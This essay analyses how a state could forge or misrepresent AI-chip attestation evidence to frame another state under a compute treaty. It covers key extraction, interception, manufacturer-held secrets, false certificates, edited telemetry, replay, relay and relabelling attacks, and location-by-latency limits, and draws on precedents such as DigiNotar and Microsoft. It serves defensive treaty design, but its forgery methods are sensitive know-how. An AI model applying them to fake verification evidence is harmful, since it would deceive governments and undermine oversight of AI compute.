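| Where the accuser gets at the chip | Chip that the forged report identifies | Traces that may remain |
|---|---|---|
| In its own laboratory, with chips it owns | One of the accuser's | Sales, shipping and resale records |
| In transit to the accused | One that the accused later receives and may register | Delays, disturbed packaging, carriers' records |
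| At the accused's site, through an insider | One that the accused is using | Entry logs, camera footage, an interrupted server, the insider |
| Over a network | One that the accused is using | System logs, changed firmware, network traffic |

An accuser can get a key most easily from a chip it owns. The accuser can spend months on the work, ruin several chips while learning, and do it all in a building closed to outsiders. But having the key gains the accuser little over using the chip honestly. A genuine chip already signs valid reports about its firmware, so the key would mainly let the accuser sign false measurements, at least until chips sign workload certificates.

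The report would still lead investigators to a chip that the accuser bought. The accuser could obscure this by buying used chips that once belonged to a company in the accused state. The manufacturer's records would then show a first sale in that state, and only records of the resale would show that the chip had changed hands. Investigators should therefore trace a chip through every later owner, and if a broker kept no records, they shouldn't assume that the last known owner still has it.

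An accuser could intercept a chip before delivery, copy its signing key and then let the delivery continue. The key is now cloned, meaning that it exists both in the chip and in the accuser's possession. The accused installs the chip, uses it normally and perhaps enters it in the treaty's register. Years later, the accuser can forge a report with the signature of a chip that the accused admits to owning.

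Good security at the accused's data centre doesn't help, because the secret was stolen before the chip arrived. Reinstalling the firmware doesn't help either, because the secret is in fuses that cannot change, so a copy stays useful for as long as verifiers accept the chip. By contrast, Shen and Qin warn that their attack could let someone plant code in certain AMD machines before sale while the machines still start normally, but they say restoring official firmware would remove that code.

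None of the published extractions took place on intercepted goods, so the difficulty of this route can only be inferred. The accuser would need to know which shipment was going where, hold it without raising suspicion, and return it in working order. Modern AI chips often travel inside complete servers or racks, which are harder to open and repack than a single card. The accused state's best evidence would come from the carriers and customs offices that handled the shipment, but they may be in the accuser's country or may have discarded their records before the accusation is made.

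An insider at the accused's site can choose chips that the accused has registered, and can tell the accuser what firmware those chips run and when they were switched off. Those details would help a forger avoid contradictions. The insider needs physical access and, for an attack like TEE.fail, control of the operating system. Large data centres usually give these to different people, so the accuser may have to recruit two people.

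According to the Ritual developer, a hardware attack of this kind is hard to conceal. Somebody has to bring equipment past guards and biometric checks, attach it to a running machine and come back for the data, and each step involves people who may talk. Google's data centres have six layers of physical access control. A software attack is easier to conceal, since one employee with the right privileges might manage it alone.

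The accused would hold most of the traces an insider left. These would help it find the thief but would be less useful for persuading other states, because the accused could have edited its own entry logs. Copies held by an outside party would be more convincing, as would a confession from the insider, though the accuser would say the confession was coerced.

**Remote intrusion.** The AMD root-secret result shows that this route can work in principle, since an intruder who gained the necessary administrative control through a network would not have to visit the building. Fabricked, a second result from 2026, also needs no physical access. It lets a malicious host forge AMD attestation reports, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with Fabricked*. The article does not mention a stolen key, so the accuser would presumably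 have to forge the reports on the victim's machine.

Remote intrusion is the only route that could reach thousands of chips without thousands of visits, and it is the one manufacturers try to close. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists the flaw behind Fabricked as a vulnerability in some Zen 5 products and gives dates for fixes. Manufacturers issued no such fixes for TEE.fail, a physical attack. A state that installs updates promptly can therefore reduce its exposure to remote intruders, but not to someone who has had physical access to the hardware.

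An intruder with that much control may not need a key if judges accept unsigned telemetry. Any signs of a break-in that the accused finds would prove only that somebody could have taken a key. A guilty state could stage a break-in on its own network to cast doubt on genuine reports, so judges would want to know whether the signs predate the accusation and whether anyone else recorded them.

Interception looks like the most useful of these routes for a patient government, because it yields keys to chips that the accused will acknowledge as its own and leaves the accused with little evidence. It is also the hardest to assess, because it depends on an attack on GPUs that nobody in this literature has demonstrated. An accuser limited to proven techniques could steal keys from server processors, then try to persuade the other members that a processor's report is evidence about the GPUs beside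 it.

### One key per chip, or one key for many

NVIDIA puts a different signing key in every GPU, so someone who steals the keys of *n* chips can sign only as those *n* chips. One key can sign any number of reports, but they will all identify the same chip. An accuser alleging large-scale training would therefore need thousands of stolen keys, or a few whose reports it could present as a sample.

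Copying many keys would also take a long time. If each GPU took only the 15 minutes that TEE.fail needed for a processor, 5,000 GPUs would take 1,250 hours, or 52 days of uninterrupted work, which is too much for one insider on night shifts. A sample of 100 chips would take 25 hours, which a well-prepared team could manage while a shipment was delayed. The number of keys an accuser can show is therefore some evidence of how it got them, and judges should be wary of an allegation of a vast violation that rests on a few dozen signatures.

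A key that many chips share would remove this limit. If 10,000 machines signed with the same key, a thief who stole it from one of them could sign for all 10,000. The accused would also lose a line of defence, because the certificate would no longer identify a single chip to find, examine and compare with its logs. The forger could attribute the report to any machine in the group, and the accused could not tell which one the key was stolen from.

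Shen and Qin explain that AMD's design permits reports signed with either a key unique to the machine or a shared key that a cloud provider deploys to its machines. A provider may prefer the shared key because customers then don't need to deal with a separate identity for each processor. The unique key is much safer for evidence against a state, and an agreement could refuse reports signed with any other.

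Ownership statements could also both protect an accused state and help to frame it. The Ritual developer describes a planned Intel scheme in which an operator signs a statement that it controls a particular processor. If the accused state had signed such statements for all its chips, a report from a chip in the accuser's laboratory would stand out because it lacked one. But a report forged with a key cloned from an intercepted chip would be more convincing, because the accused would already have confirmed that the chip was its own.

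### If the signature scheme itself is weak

The thefts described so far require access to a chip, assuming the signature scheme is sound. A mathematical weakness in the scheme could let an accuser compute a signing key from public information.

On 5 December 2026, the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that while testing unreleased models they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, pose no immediate threat to the public, and do not affect the US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Before this announcement, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had confirmed a discovery that was new, valid and relevant to algorithms in use, according to *UK cyber agency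 confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026).

It is not public whether the affected algorithms include any signature scheme. If the weaknesses concern only encryption, which keeps messages secret, attestation signatures may be unaffected. The signature schemes that processors use are public, however. Asad and colleagues state that AMD signs its reports with ECDSA P-384, and the key extracted from Intel's SGX in the WireTap attack was also an ECDSA key. Anyone can look up an NVIDIA GPU's scheme in the chip's certificates, which identify the algorithm used to sign them.

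ECDSA, the elliptic curve digital signature algorithm, relates the signing key *k* to the public key *K* by

*K* = *kG*

where *G* is a fixed, publicly known point on a curve, and *kG* means adding *G* to itself *k* times under the curve's own rule for addition. Computing *K* from *k* is quick. The security of the scheme depends on nobody being able to work back from *K* to *k* in a reasonable time.

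If a weakness let an accuser compute a chip's private key *k* from its public key *K*, the accuser would not need to touch the accused's hardware. The chip's certificate contains *K*, and the chip supplies the certificate to any verifier that asks. The accuser could then sign as that chip without disturbing its packaging or leaving signs of an intrusion in the logs. If the manufacturer's root key used the same scheme, the accuser might also compute that key and certify chips that never existed. Giving every chip its own key would no longer protect against forgery. A guilty state could also dispute a genuine report by saying that its accuser had computed the key.

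A lesser weakness might not help a forger in practice, since even half the work of finding a key could take longer than the age of the universe. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and an improved attack on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected systems in use. But the HAWK attack recovered signing keys for a weaker version of the scheme in a few hours, as *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains, so anyone could check it by asking for a signature on a message of their choice. An accused state that obtained such an attack on ECDSA could let the judges choose a chip and a sentence, then sign the sentence with that chip's key to show that forgery is possible.

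Few states are likely to be in that position. Anthropic and OpenAI reported their findings to the US government first, and Britain learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels. The British agency's chief technology officer expected that exploiting it would remain "the domain of national security". If so, the risk would be lower for people with bank accounts than for a government that fears being framed by another government. If the United States or Britain presented signed reports against a rival next year, the rival could fairly ask whether the signatures used an affected algorithm. The accuser might be unable to answer without revealing a secret.

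Replacing a weak scheme would be slow for chips already in use. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027. Otto (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the episode had made the ability to change algorithms the measure of readiness. Software can often change algorithms with an update, but a chip probably cannot if its unchangeable boot code creates its identity under one scheme. The parties to an agreement that relied on such chips might have to replace them or stop treating their signatures as proof.

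## What could be forged through the manufacturer's systems?

Stealing keys from individual chips is slow and requires access to each machine. An accuser could forge much more through the chips' manufacturer. NVIDIA certifies each GPU's identity, publishes the reference values for its firmware, runs the service that passes or fails attestation reports, and stores the telemetry of customers who use Fleet Intelligence. An intruder, an employee or a government with a court order who controlled one of those systems could forge records about chips without having access to them.

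### Who handles a key before the customer does

*ZTEE*, an essay from the Ethereum research company Flashbots, describes how a chip is made and given its signing key. Designers write the chip's logic and a foundry prints it in silicon. The chip then gets its key, and other firms package and test the chip before delivery. As many as 10 parties may have access to the chip in those last steps alone. The verification service receives a database of the chips' public keys, which it later uses to recognise the chips.

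| Stage | Who has access | What a dishonest party could do |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Designers and suppliers of licensed components | Add hidden circuitry that leaks the key |
| Fabrication | The foundry | Change the circuit from the approved design |
| Key creation | The chip alone, or a factory machine and its operators | Keep a copy, if the key was made outside the chip |
| Certification | Whoever can use the issuing keys | Certify a key that belongs to no chip |
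| Packaging, testing and delivery | Up to 10 firms | Extract the key from a chip that is not yet protected |
| Use | The manufacturer's online services | Issue a false verdict or edit stored records |

One company can fill several of these roles. Intel designs, manufactures and verifies its own processors, while NVIDIA designs its GPUs and pays foundries to make them.

The risk of forgery depends largely on where the chip's secret key is created. In key injection, a factory machine generates the key and writes it into the chip. Whoever runs the machine can keep a copy, and inspecting the finished chip would not reveal this. Flashbots rejects the method for that reason. Alternatively, the chip can generate its own secret key, either from electrical noise or from tiny irregularities in the silicon that differ from chip to chip. Only the public key then has to leave the chip, and the factory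 signs a certificate for it.

Both methods are in use. OpenTitan, an open-source design for security chips, supports both injected and self-generated secrets. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* covers an open design for the security component of larger chips, in which the chip produces a request for its own certificate. The guide recommends keeping the certifier's key in a hardware security module (a hardened device that uses keys without revealing them) on an isolated manufacturing network.

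If a chip generates its own key, the factory can't keep a copy, but it can still certify a fake chip. The certifier signs the public key it receives. If someone sends it a public key made on a laptop and nobody checks where the key came from, the resulting certificate will look like any other.

NVIDIA acknowledges the danger in manuals for some of its other products. *Factory Secure Key Provisioning*, written for its vehicle computers, warns that a factory floor may not be very secure and describes how to encrypt secrets on their way into the chip. *fTPM Provisioning*, for small embedded computers, advises discarding a device's secret once its certificate exists. An outsider can't verify that anyone followed this advice. The fused identity key that Gu and colleagues describe in data-centre GPUs is compatible with either method.

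### What Intel, AMD and NVIDIA keep

An SGX processor proves its identity with a secret called the root provisioning key. According to Morphisms' *Key Derivation*, a set of third-party notes, Intel generates these keys in a secure offline facility and stores all of them. If so, Intel could presumably compute the key that certifies a processor's attestation keys, and so could someone who copied its database. Intel says that it also generates a random root seal key for each processor, burns it into the fuses and removes all traces from its own systems. That key protects data that the processor stores, so removing it doesn't protect the provisioning keys.

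Intel documents a different arrangement for servers with several processors. The processors generate shared platform keys at random when someone assembles the server. They encrypt these keys for Intel's registration service, which uses them to derive the public key it will certify. The matching private key comes from the same platform keys, so anyone who could decrypt them could probably compute the private key too. This is an inference, because Intel describes its service as deriving only the public key.

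A server's owner has some control over whether Intel keeps its platform keys. Intel stores the encrypted keys if the owner registers the server directly, but uses them only long enough to issue the certificate if the owner registers it indirectly. A flag in the certificate shows which method the owner used, and nobody can change it unless the server generates new keys. A state that fears being framed should therefore register indirectly, though it would still have to trust Intel to delete the keys as it says it does.

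AMD's documents do not state whether the company retains its chips' secrets, but they strongly suggest that it does. According to AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025), a customer can request a certificate by sending a chip's identifier and its firmware version numbers. The request contains no public key, yet AMD's service returns a certificate for the correct one, even for firmware that AMD has not yet released.

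To do that, AMD must either store every public key the chip might ever use or be able to compute them. On the processor generation called Milan, three of the version numbers can each take 128 values and a fourth can take 256, so each chip has

128 × 128 × 128 × 256 = 2²⁹ ≈ 537 million

possible keys. Storing all of these would take about 26 gigabytes per chip. It is much more likely that AMD keeps a secret for each chip, or can recreate one, and computes the key when somebody asks. enclaive's *TCB Versioning* supports this reading, because it describes the signing key as a combination of a fused secret and the version numbers. AMD's service uses hardware security modules, so an intruder might be able to request certificates without being able to copy the secrets behind them.

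A forger would need less guesswork with the keys that AMD provides to cloud companies, because their certificates identify the company, while an ordinary chip's signature identifies only the chip. AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) describes a 256-bit seed for each combination of cloud company and processor generation, from which AMD derives that company's signing keys. AMD's key service maintains the seeds, according to enclaive's *AMD SEV PKI*. A thief with the seed of a state-owned cloud company could therefore forge reports that identify that company.

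NVIDIA's clearest statement about who holds the signing keys covers the switches that connect GPUs in its GB200 racks. According to NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View*, only the component that signs holds its own identity key. If the same is true of GPUs, which is an inference, NVIDIA has no GPU keys for anyone to steal. A treaty body that planned to rely on GPU signatures should ask NVIDIA to confirm in writing whether this is true, and have someone audit the answer.

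The switch documents also roughly indicate how many places can issue certificates. NVIDIA describes a root certificate, an intermediate one at headquarters, and several issuing certificates for each manufacturing facility. NVIDIA's *NDIS Platform Root Certificate* publishes hashes of these certificates, so an investigator can tell which one issued a suspicious identity. The chain for GPUs also includes a provisioner certificate, so several factories probably issue GPU certificates too. That gives a thief more targets, although a key stolen from one factory would not compromise certificates from the others.

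### Four powers and what each could fake

| Power | Access it requires | What it could fake | What outsiders could examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying retained chip secrets | The database or security module that holds them | Reports from real chips, including the accused's | A signed report that passes every check |
| Certifying a chip that does not exist | Use of an issuing key | Any number of new chips | A signed report and the false certificate |
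| Altering reference values or verdicts | The verification service or its signing keys | A pass for false firmware, or a fail for an honest chip | A signed reference file or token |
| Editing stored telemetry | Permission to change the database | Power draw, utilisation, addresses, inventory | No chip signature; at most a signed export |

**Copied secrets** would do the most damage. Extracting keys from thousands of GPUs by hand would take weeks, but a database of 5,000 secrets is a small file that could be copied quickly. The accuser could then look up the secrets for the chips on the accused's register and use them to sign as every one of those chips. The accused would find no trace of the theft, because nobody would have been near its hardware.

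**A false certificate** would save the accuser the $150 million that 5,000 real H100s would cost. With the manufacturer's issuing key, the accuser could, for almost nothing, certify chips that don't exist. It would still need an informer or purchase papers to link those chips to the accused, just as it would with real ones.

The false certificate would also be permanent evidence against the forger. Anyone can look up an AMD processor's certificate by the chip's identifier, and AMD's service returns an error if no such chip exists. A forger who had stolen only the issuing key would therefore also have to add the invented chip to the service. If the forger used a real chip's identifier instead, the service would return a certificate with a different public key for the same chip and firmware, which would show that one of the two certificates was false. However, AMD gives every chip certificate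 the serial number zero and does not store the certificates it issues, so investigators could not look for the forgery by checking a list of issued certificates.

**A false verdict or reference value** requires no chip key. An accuser who controlled the verification service could make an honest chip fail its check and then allege that the accused had tampered with the firmware, which many agreements would treat as a violation in itself. The accuser could also have the service approve a report with an invalid signature. Either way, the service would sign the result as usual.

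Reference files are harder than verdicts to falsify without anyone noticing, because other customers download the same files and may have kept earlier copies. A verdict can go to a single client, and the accused may never see it. Judges can refuse to accept a token without the chip's report. With the report, they can expose a false verdict by checking the signature and comparing the hashes themselves.

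**Edited telemetry** doesn't require a chip key either, and it leaves the fewest traces. Someone who could change the Fleet Intelligence database could add a month of heavy tensor-core activity to the records of the accused's real machines, or add machines that the accused does not have. These edits would not invalidate any chip's signature, and if the accuser exported the altered inventory as a signed report, NVIDIA's signature on it would be valid.

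The accused state would be in a better position if it had kept its own copy of what its machines sent. NVIDIA lets customers write sample output from the agent to a local file to see what it collects. But the accused controls that file, so the accuser would say the accused had edited it. A state that never enrolled its machines would be harder to frame this way, because the accuser would have to explain why a secret training site was reporting to an American company.

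### Four thefts and how they came to light

RSA, an American security company, lost the kind of secret that a chipmaker might retain. Each of its SecurID tokens uses a secret seed to compute a login code that changes every minute or so, and RSA kept copies of the seeds. In March 2011 intruders got in through a phishing email. RSA said its staff detected the attack while it was in progress, and it announced the attack on 17 March. In June it confirmed that someone had used the stolen information in an attack on the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, and it offered to replace customers' tokens. Former employees told *Wired* in 2021 that the intruders had taken the seeds.

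The reported theft from Gemalto took far longer to emerge, and it came out through a leak. Gemalto, then the world's largest maker of SIM cards, put a secret key in each card and sent a copy to the phone company. In February 2015 *The Intercept* published documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), which described how the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, had stolen such keys in bulk. The documents dated from 2010, almost five years earlier.

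Gemalto investigated for six days and concluded that the two agencies had probably attacked it in 2010 and 2011, but had reached only its office networks and could not have stolen keys on a massive scale there. It said the agencies had aimed to intercept keys on their way to phone companies, and that by 2010 it was already using a secure transfer system with most customers. Security researchers doubted that anyone could establish so much in six days about intrusions more than three years old. A chipmaker facing a similar allegation might not be able to say which keys were safe.

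DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates for websites, is the closest parallel to a chipmaker that certifies false chips. On 10 July 2011 an intruder issued the first false certificate, for Google's websites. DigiNotar noticed the break-in on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it found, but did not tell the public. In late August an Iranian user asked on a Google forum why the Chrome browser was warning about Gmail's certificate. Chrome had a built-in list of the certificates Google used, and this one did not match.

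The company took nine days to notice the forgery, and the public learned of it after about seven weeks. Fox-IT, the firm that investigated, counted at least 531 false certificates. It also found serial numbers that matched no known certificate, so nobody could be sure the list was complete.

The Microsoft case shows what someone can do with the signing key of an online service. A hacking group based in China obtained a key that Microsoft had created in 2016 to sign login tokens for consumer accounts. Because of a flaw in Microsoft's checks, tokens signed with it also opened business and government email. From mid-May 2023 the group read the mail of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. The US State Department detected the intrusion on 15 June through an alert it had written for unusual access to mail. The alert relied on detailed logs that Microsoft then sold only with more expensive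 licences. In April 2024 a US government review board reported that Microsoft still didn't know how or when the group had obtained the key.

In two of these cases, outsiders exposed the forgery because they could check it against other records, Chrome's list of certificates in one case and the State Department's logs in the other. DigiNotar and Microsoft had both failed to warn them. A state that worries about forged chip reports should also keep independent records rather than count on the manufacturer to notice a theft first.

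Spies can use a stolen key for years without their victims knowing, but someone framing a state has to show the forgery to other states, and the accused will hear about it. An innocent state will immediately know that the report is false, but will have difficulty proving that to anyone else. The Microsoft case suggests that even a well-funded investigation may never find out how a key was taken.

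### Orders from a government

The US government might not have to steal anything to forge evidence, because Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are American companies and it could try to compel one of them to help. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* suggests that a national security letter could force a processor manufacturer to disclose its signing keys, but labels the idea speculative. These letters demand records and forbid the recipient to mention the demand. The US government issued more than 11,000 of them in 2023.

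These letters probably wouldn't work, because US law limits them to certain kinds of records, such as telephone billing and bank records. Courts have demanded more than records. In 2013 a federal court secretly ordered Lavabit, a small email company, to give the FBI the private key that protected all its users' connections. The founder refused until the court imposed fines of $5,000 a day, then handed over the key and closed the service.

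A government can more easily demand a key than make a company sign something against its will. In February 2016 a US court ordered Apple to write software to help the FBI unlock an attacker's iPhone. Apple fought the order in public, and the government dropped the case the next month after getting into the phone another way. With a copied key, a government could do the signing itself, and the company might never learn what the key was for. If the key could not leave its security module, the government would need help from people who could operate the module, so more people would know.

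The same suspicion applies to other countries. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support state intelligence work. If China accused a neighbour based on reports signed by Huawei chips, the neighbour could reasonably ask whether the Chinese state also had the signing keys.

China has already raised such doubts about NVIDIA. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, its internet regulator, summoned the company to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip NVIDIA had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips, and American AI experts' claims that NVIDIA's technology for tracking and remotely disabling chips was mature. NVIDIA replied that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later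 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a blog post that backdoors and kill switches would help hackers.

The regulator published no technical evidence for its concern, and there are good engineering reasons to believe NVIDIA. But the denial was about access to chips, and an accuser could frame China without that access. Somebody could misuse an issuing key at a factory or edit a table in the company's cloud, and NVIDIA's statement would still be true. A treaty body could also learn little about a later case from China's early complaint, since a state that intended to cheat would have every reason to complain in advance.

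### What a manufacturer stands to lose

A chipmaker has little to gain from forging evidence. If one forgery were discovered, customers and governments would have reason to doubt every chip the company had sold. The Ritual developer's essay quotes Dionna Glaze, a former Google engineer, making a similar point about cloud companies, that ordering anyone to steal from customers makes no business sense because a single whistleblower could destroy the business.

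The precedents only partly support this. DigiNotar went bankrupt within a month of its exposure. But RSA kept selling tokens, though its parent company, EMC, spent $66 million on the aftermath in one quarter, and Microsoft kept its government customers. NVIDIA is much larger than DigiNotar and harder to replace, so it might lose less business from a scandal than Glaze's argument implies, at least among buyers who have no good alternative. Governments that already want to build their own chips would be the first to leave.

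Not everyone who could act in the company's name shares its incentives. An employee could profit from selling a key to a foreign intelligence service, even though the shareholders would bear the loss. An engineer acting under a secret court order may face prison for telling anyone. In either case the directors could deny the forgery in good faith, so their denial would be very weak evidence that it didn't happen. An agreement could reduce the risk by dividing control of the keys so that no employee could use them alone.

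A manufacturer that discovers a theft has a reason to keep quiet, as DigiNotar did, because admitting it would cast doubt on all its chips. Its silence would hurt an innocent state, which would need the manufacturer's access logs to show that somebody had copied a key. A guilty state could exploit the same doubts by blaming the manufacturer for a genuine report. Flashbots raises the possibility that someone could frame a manufacturer with faked inspection images, since an image of a dismantled chip is hard to tie to a particular chip. Manufacturers would therefore benefit from a duty to preserve their logs and open them to outside investigators. This duty would help an honest company clear its name, whereas a company that volunteered its logs only after an accusation would probably seem to be choosing what the investigators saw.

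## Can genuine reports be replayed or tied to a false place?

An accuser may be able to frame a state by misrepresenting a genuine report, without a stolen key or help from inside a manufacturer. The accuser can present an old report as new (a replay), pass a live challenge to a chip somewhere else and present the answer as local (a relay), or attach a true report to a false story (relabelling). The signature is valid in all three cases because a real chip made it.

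If a company in the accused state rents out GPUs in confidential-computing mode, the accuser can rent one briefly and request a genuine report with a nonce it chooses. For the price of that rental, it gets a signature from a chip on the accused state's own register and only has to invent the rest of the evidence.

| Misuse | What is true | What is false | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | The chip's signature | The date | A nonce or timestamp from outside the accuser's control |
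| Relay | The signature and the date | The machine or place that seemed to answer | The reply time, or opening the machine |
| Relabelling | Everything the chip signed | The owner, the place or the explanation | Records and witnesses from outside the chip |

### Who chose the nonce?

A verifier who chooses a fresh nonce for each report can reject replays, but anyone else who reads the report has to trust the verifier about when they chose the nonce.

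An inspector who works for the accuser could show a council of member states a signed report whose nonce is three years old, from before the agreement existed or from when somebody else owned the chip. The accuser can also backdate a report, presenting one it obtained today as proof of what happened last spring. The firmware versions in the report limit backdating a little, since a report that lists a driver released in June can't date from May. Otherwise the council has only the accuser's word for the date.

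Technical standards mostly assume that whoever checks a report is on the same side as whoever relies on it. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, separates the verifier, which examines the evidence, from the relying party, which decides what to do about it. Tschofenig (2026), in *Freshness for Evidence in CSRs*, requires one of these two to supply the nonce. In a treaty dispute the council is the relying party, and an accuser acting as verifier can supply the nonce as required and still mislead the council. The council could choose the nonce itself, an option the IETF's *Freshness for Remote Attestation* (2026) describes, but then it would have to be involved before anyone made an accusation.

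A public source of nonces would avoid that problem. The IETF's *Epoch Markers* (2026) describes a separate system that sends the same "time ticks" to all participants. Kohls and Diaz (2021), in *VerLoc*, a system for checking the locations of servers, suggest a random value that anyone can look up, such as the hash of the first bitcoin block published after a set time. If nobody could have predicted the value, a report that contains it must be at least as recent. To prevent backdating, the inspector could also deposit a hash of the report with an independent party on the day it arrives. The two steps together bracket the time of signing:

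*t*(public value) ≤ *t*(signature) ≤ *t*(deposit)

Both steps require almost no resources, and an agreement could refuse any report that lacks them. Fleet Intelligence gets its nonces through NVIDIA's servers, so NVIDIA could testify to a report's date if it had logged when it issued each nonce. Most states would probably accept NVIDIA's testimony, but a state accused by the United States might not. The bracket only shows when somebody signed the report, so a thief with a cloned key could also produce a report that satisfies it.

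### An answer from another machine

Even a nonce from an honest inspector doesn't prevent a relay. Whoever receives the nonce can pass it to a genuine device and return that device's answer, as Sardar (2026) explained at an IETF meeting in March. In one version, which security researchers call the cuckoo attack, an untrustworthy machine in front of the verifier forwards the questions to a trustworthy one. *Misbinding Attacks on Secure Device Pairing and Bootstrapping* (2019) recounts a proposal to check first that a genuine security module signed the answer, which is all that ordinary attestation establishes, and then that the module is inside the particular machine being verified.

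Some products still accept genuine reports from the wrong machine. Some programs check a server's attestation evidence while setting up an encrypted connection to it. The IETF's *Intra-handshake Attestation* (2026) reports that an attacker can make such a program accept evidence from a different machine, a flaw with a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. The TEE.fail researchers found that one GPU's report could be used in place of another's, because nothing bound the report to a particular virtual machine (the simulated computer that a cloud customer rents).

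Intel (2026) already checks the processor and GPU together. An IETF draft specifies the results of a similar check for Microsoft's Azure cloud, for customers who need proof that the processor, virtual machine and GPUs belong together. *PRA-TLS* (2026) instead uses two protected programs that derive the same secret only if they run on the same machine. One encrypts the verifier's nonce and the other has to decrypt it, which fails if the report came from another machine.

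These repairs protect a customer who wants to know which machine is answering. They do less for an accused state when the accuser is the customer, because the accuser knows which machine answered and is lying to everyone else. They would help more if the accuser were trying to deceive an honest inspector. The accuser might lead the inspector to a server in the accused state's territory that forwards every challenge to a chip abroad. The inspector would choose the nonce, receive a valid signature and sincerely testify that the chip was in that territory.

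### True reports with false stories

Relabelling a genuine report as another organisation's takes the least technical skill. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes an attacker who gets a genuine report from a machine it owns, obtains the certificates that some organisation publishes, and presents the two together. A verifier who can't tell that the report and certificates come from different machines accepts the attacker's machine as the organisation's. The attacker in that paper wants to benefit from the organisation's reputation, but an accuser could use the same documents to get the organisation blamed for a machine it doesn't own.

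Labels on the hardware are no safer. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a US indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly showed inspectors dummy servers bearing manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers in place of equipment already shipped to China. Somebody could use the same stickers to invent a violation instead of hiding one. Avellar and Grunewald recommend confirming serial numbers by attesting a chip while it is switched on. That would expose a dummy, but it would not show who put a working chip there.

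A genuine failed check could also be passed off as evidence of tampering, because healthy chips sometimes fail attestation. NVIDIA repairs certain Hopper GPUs by burning fuses that permanently switch off faulty memory channels, so customers don't have to return them. The repair changes the chip's measurements. Drivers older than version 550.127.05 don't account for this change, so the GPU fails attestation with a measurement mismatch error. NVIDIA's advisory lists five affected driver versions, states that these failures are "not a security vulnerability", and recommends a newer driver.

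An accuser could use a report from a repaired chip with an old driver as strong evidence for a false accusation of tampering. The signature would be genuine, the nonce could be fresh, and NVIDIA's own verification service might return the failure. The accuser would only have to add that the accused had altered the firmware to hide a training run. The service's result wouldn't contradict this, because NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists only "success" and "fail" as values for the measurement comparison, and the value would be "fail" for both a repaired chip and a tampered one.

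Attestation can also fail for innocent reasons other than the memory repair. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* warns customers that GPU attestation might fail with a mismatch in measurement record 9, and says that Google and NVIDIA are working on a fix. Judges should ask which measurement failed and under which driver before they discuss motives. If the accused blames a memory repair, inspectors can install a current driver and test the same chip again. A chip with unaltered firmware should pass. A state that had altered its firmware could cite the advisory too, but its chip would still fail unless the state had restored the firmware before the retest.

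### How reply time limits distance

None of these reports contains a location, so an accuser who needs one has to get it from somewhere else. The most promising technical source is the time a chip takes to answer a landmark server, which sends it a nonce and measures the round-trip time (*RTT*) until the signed answer arrives. The signal covers the distance *d* twice, at a speed of at most *v*, and the chip needs some processing time *t* to sign:

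*RTT* ≥ 2*d*/*v* + *t*

Rearranged, this gives an upper limit on the distance:

*d* ≤ *v*(*RTT* − *t*)/2

Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. If the answer arrives after 5 ms, and the landmark makes no allowance for processing, the responder is at most 200 × 5/2 = 500 km away. A chip 3,000 km away cannot answer in less than 30 ms, because the round trip alone takes 2 × 3,000/200 = 30 ms.

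The chip can't sign a nonce before receiving it, so nobody can make the chip look nearer than it is by having its answer arrive early. But anyone who controls the chip or its network connection can delay the answer, which can make the chip look farther away. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, call this one-sided evidence because a quick answer shows that a machine is near the landmark, but a slow one doesn't show whether it is inside or outside a forbidden region.

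*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), applies the limit to a landmark in Osaka. Signals between Osaka and Tokyo take 4.665 ms each way, so a chip in Tokyo can show that it is within 933 km of the landmark, which excludes China for practical purposes. Signals from Shanghai take 24.24 ms each way, so a chip there can show only that it is within 4,848 km. A regulator could not then rule out China and would have reason to investigate.

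An enemy of the Tokyo chip's owner could exploit this without touching the chip. If a hostile network company added 40 ms to each round trip, the limit would grow from 933 km to 4,933 km, and the measurement would no longer rule out Shanghai. The owner might even be suspected of causing the delay. Mulligan (2025), in *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, notes that an owner who slowed a chip's replies would produce a suspiciously large search area, which regulators could take as a sign of tampering. That inference is risky because other people can slow replies too, and replies are often slow without any interference. IAPS gives an average round trip of about 356 ms between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly more than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far. A slow reply by itself is only a reason to measure again over another network.

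### Where the limit can mislead

The landmark's operator chooses *t*, the allowance for processing time, and exaggerating it makes the circle smaller. Suppose an answer takes 12 ms. With no allowance, the chip could be up to 1,200 km away. If the accuser claims that signing took 10 ms, the limit falls to 200 km, which may be enough to put the chip on the wrong side of a border. Judges should set *t* to zero unless an independent party has measured the shortest time that chip model needs to sign.

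The assumed signal speed, *v*, matters for a similar reason. Radio and laser links can carry signals at nearly 300 km per millisecond, and using that speed would raise the 500 km limit to 750 km. Nobody can beat a limit based on that speed, but IAPS warns that many chips close to a landmark, perhaps more than half, would then fail to prove where they are.

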